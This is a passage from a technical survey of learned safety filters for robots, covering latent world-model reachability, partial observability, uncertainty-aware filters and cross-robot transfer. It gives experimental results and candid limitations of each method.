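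In one experiment, a simulated car with constant speed had to steer past two obstacles. During testing, the researchers randomly changed its speed and steering by up to 100%. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the learned value fell below the threshold on an average of 2.4 steps with the moving threshold and 3.4 with a fixed one. Without the random changes, the averages were 0 and 1.2.

The difference was larger in a harder driving task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each:

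| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the safe controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Moving threshold, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Moving threshold, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Moving threshold, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the moving threshold cut the number of unsafe steps by about three quarters without using the safe controller more or reaching fewer goals. This suggests that the filter intervened at better moments. But both experiments measure safety with the same learned value that the filter uses, so they don't show how many actual collisions the filter prevented.

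## Safety filters that work from images and other sensor data

Most of the filters described so far require a known state and a margin that the designer can write as a formula. For the car, the state is two numbers and the margin is $\ell = p$. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has only camera images and its own joint angles. The images don't show how the sweets lie inside the bag, and no simple formula gives the distance to a spill, although anyone can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled.

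Earlier work on images mostly treated safety as collision avoidance. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists a 2021 racing system by Chen and others that compressed a 192-by-144-pixel camera image and the car's speed into 40 numbers for its control and safety networks. It also lists *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, a 2022 paper by Kai-Chieh Hsu and others, whose networks took four smaller images at a time and had to work in unfamiliar surroundings. The racing filter with 16,000 inputs also used images, but they were computer-generated.

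### Reachability inside a learned model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both the state and the margin from recorded data. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
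2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the labels. It serves as the margin function.
3. Use reinforcement learning to solve the discounted safety Bellman equation inside the world model. This gives a value $V(z)$ and a safety policy.
4. At each step of operation, predict the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to, and filter the action according to the value there.

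The classifier minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\} + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\},$$

which is zero when every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every failed one at most $-\delta$. The positive constant $\delta$ rules out the useless solution $\ell = 0$.

The third step needs no further real-world interaction, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything during training of the safety policy. However, the recorded data must include some failures, because the world model can't predict kinds of events that are missing from the data. In the first experiment, each simulated run starts from a recorded observation and stops after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data.

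Some world models predict a range of next states. The update then averages over them, which can hide a likely failure, as in the earlier drone example.

### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem that can be solved on a grid, in which a car with constant speed and limited turn rate must steer around a disc. The filter received only an overhead image and the car's heading. Its value had the wrong sign at 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a network trained on the true state and equations. From 250 states where safety was possible, the image-based policy stayed safe in 240 cases and the true-state policy in 246. Compression therefore reduced performance only slightly here, but the 2,000 training runs covered this small environment thoroughly.

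The second test had no such reference. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fall at step 28. The table compares three ways of making the arm safe over 50 runs each, including SQRL, a filter that learns the probability of failure.

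| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best on all three measures, though 10 failures against 18 is not a large difference for 50 runs.

For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 were random motions and 150 ended in a spill. To get a repeatable bad policy, the researchers trained one on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 runs lost a single Skittle. The filter did not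 change the result for a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs either way.

The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

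Even an exact solution in step 3 would guarantee only that the safety policy avoids what the classifier labels as failures, provided the world behaves as the world model predicts. The practical method doesn't guarantee even this, because reinforcement learning solves the equation only approximately. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, accordingly treats latent filters as empirical safeguards without strict guarantees. The evidence for them consists of tests, and each learned part can fail in a different way.

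### Information that never reaches the filter

A colour camera can't measure temperature, so a safety filter that relies on one can miss overheating. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the temperature exceeded 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and a colour camera, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials with the colour camera alone.

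An ordinary accuracy score would have given little warning. A simple classifier on the encoded colour images was right 87% of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When the safe and overheated classes were weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues recommend estimating what share of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. The estimate was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared.

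They then trained a third world model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The filter based on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images contained no more information than before. The model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the filter chose the right action. But it still couldn't detect when that action was needed, and it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera.

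Sometimes the camera shows a failure but not the danger beforehand. In a second experiment, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The filter here used the world model to predict failure over the next 16 steps, without a reachability value. With the camera alone, the model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the motions that caused one. Adding a touch sensor on the gripper reduced the number of such motions to one.

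Kim and colleagues corrected the optimism by lowering the probability at which the filter intervenes, until it would let through about 12% of spills. After this calibration, both versions spilled in 14% of 50 runs with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the version with touch allowed 60% of pours, while the camera-only version allowed only 18%.

An encoder can also discard information that is visible in the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares a filter that uses a planner's latent state with one that uses a separate encoder, which is trained only on the safety labels and outputs 20 numbers. When the researchers set both filters to miss the same share of hazards, the one with the separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions.

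### Errors in the classifier

The training loss requires every safe image to score at least $\delta$, whether the blocks stand firmly or are about to fall. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 until they fall and -1 afterwards. By the discounted equation, a state from which a fall is inevitable in $n$ steps then has the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this value is positive when $n$ is seven or more, so the filter would detect an inevitable fall only in the last six steps before it. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3, as in the Skittles test, would extend that to nine steps.

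The abrupt jump also makes the value unsuitable for smooth filters, which need it to change gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the bound on how steeply the value can change grows in proportion to the same bound for the margin. Their method, LatentCBF, therefore uses a smoother margin. They report that it completed tasks twice as often as filters that switch between two policies.

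A filter trained on wrong labels learns to permit a failure or to avoid something harmless. People provided the Skittles labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* includes prompts for a model to judge which of two images is safer under a written safety constraint. This could save much of the labelling work, and comparisons contain more information about near misses than yes-or-no labels do. But if the model misread the constraint, the filter would inherit the error. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure with an image while the robot is running. In its tests, distances between raw latent states were a poor guide to failure, so it trains an additional network to map the states into a more suitable space.

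### Predictions outside the training data

When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter became too cautious and marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Missing data can also make a filter too permissive. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without examples of the car entering a certain failure region. When the planned actions led there, the model predicted images of the car jumping back to a safe place.

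Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution, and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H(\text{average of the distributions}) - \text{average of their } H,$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of spread. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome is random but familiar, and $u$ is zero. If each predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, the networks lack data and $u$ is large. The margin becomes

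$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. The safety policy therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

Conformal prediction sets the limit $\varepsilon$ from held-out recordings. This bounds how often the filter flags familiar transitions, but not how many dangerous ones it misses, because bounding the misses would require examples of unfamiliar transitions, which are unavailable.

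In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions. The last variant counts randomness as well as disagreement.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
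| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained under the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode the task policy five times as often. Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary filter.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement between the networks stayed low throughout the zone, and the car crashed. The moving threshold of Huriot and colleagues also failed, because both estimates it compares came from the same wrong model.

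Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value in that ball. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the filter steered away in time. Because the method relies on the encoder, it can't detect errors about things the images don't show, such as wax overheating.

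They prove a bound on how often the actual error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their hardware test, the bound is 45% of steps plus $17/T$ for a run of $T$ steps, and it holds with 75% probability. The bound also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, which the filter's interventions can prevent. The 480 hardware runs are better evidence. A Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and they replayed successful and failed attempts under four filters. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failed attempts as theirs. In simulation with similar disturbances, UNISafe had fewer failures than their method but often stalled.

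*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the game between control and disturbance. It trains an opponent to perturb the world model's predictions, so that the filter accounts for harmful model errors before they happen.

### Using one filter on several robots

A world model trained on one arm is of little use for predicting the behavior of an arm with longer links or more joints, and the same hand movement can swing an elbow into an obstacle on one robot but not on another. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter for several two-armed robots.

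A pretrained network, HoloBrain-0, turns the camera images and joint angles into one vector for each link of the robot and one for each patch of the scene. CrossSafe adds each link's velocity and its position relative to the arm's reach. It then combines each link's vector with those of the scene patches, using their distance and direction from the link. The critic scores every link and takes approximately the lowest score, and the safety policy outputs a movement for every joint, so both work with any number of links.

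CrossSafe trains in a simulator that computes the distance between the robot and the obstacle, so it needs no world model or failure classifier. The tests covered five robots and five tasks, with a drink carton in the robot's path and a planner that ignored it. The table gives the share of runs with a collision. The last column shows results for a filter trained only on the four robots other than the one being tested.

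| Robot | No filter | Robot included in training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

Some of what the filter learns transfers to robots left out of training, but unevenly. Two robots collided less often when they were left out of training than when they were included, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. The transferred filter made collisions more frequent on the Piper. Tabbara and colleagues consider the Franka the clearest test because it has seven joints per arm, while the others have six. Its improvement of 5.6 percentage points over 250 runs could be due to chance.

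A robot that collides in half its runs isn't safe, and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that collision rates remain high and that the filter has no formal guarantee. The discount may be partly responsible, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 25 steps a second, a collision one second ahead has only 7% of the weight of an immediate one. All the tests were in simulation with one type of stationary obstacle, and HoloBrain-0's training data may already have included the left-out robots. The filter took 73 milliseconds per decision on their GPU, but 25 decisions a second allow only 40 milliseconds each, so a physical robot would need faster hardware or a lower control rate.
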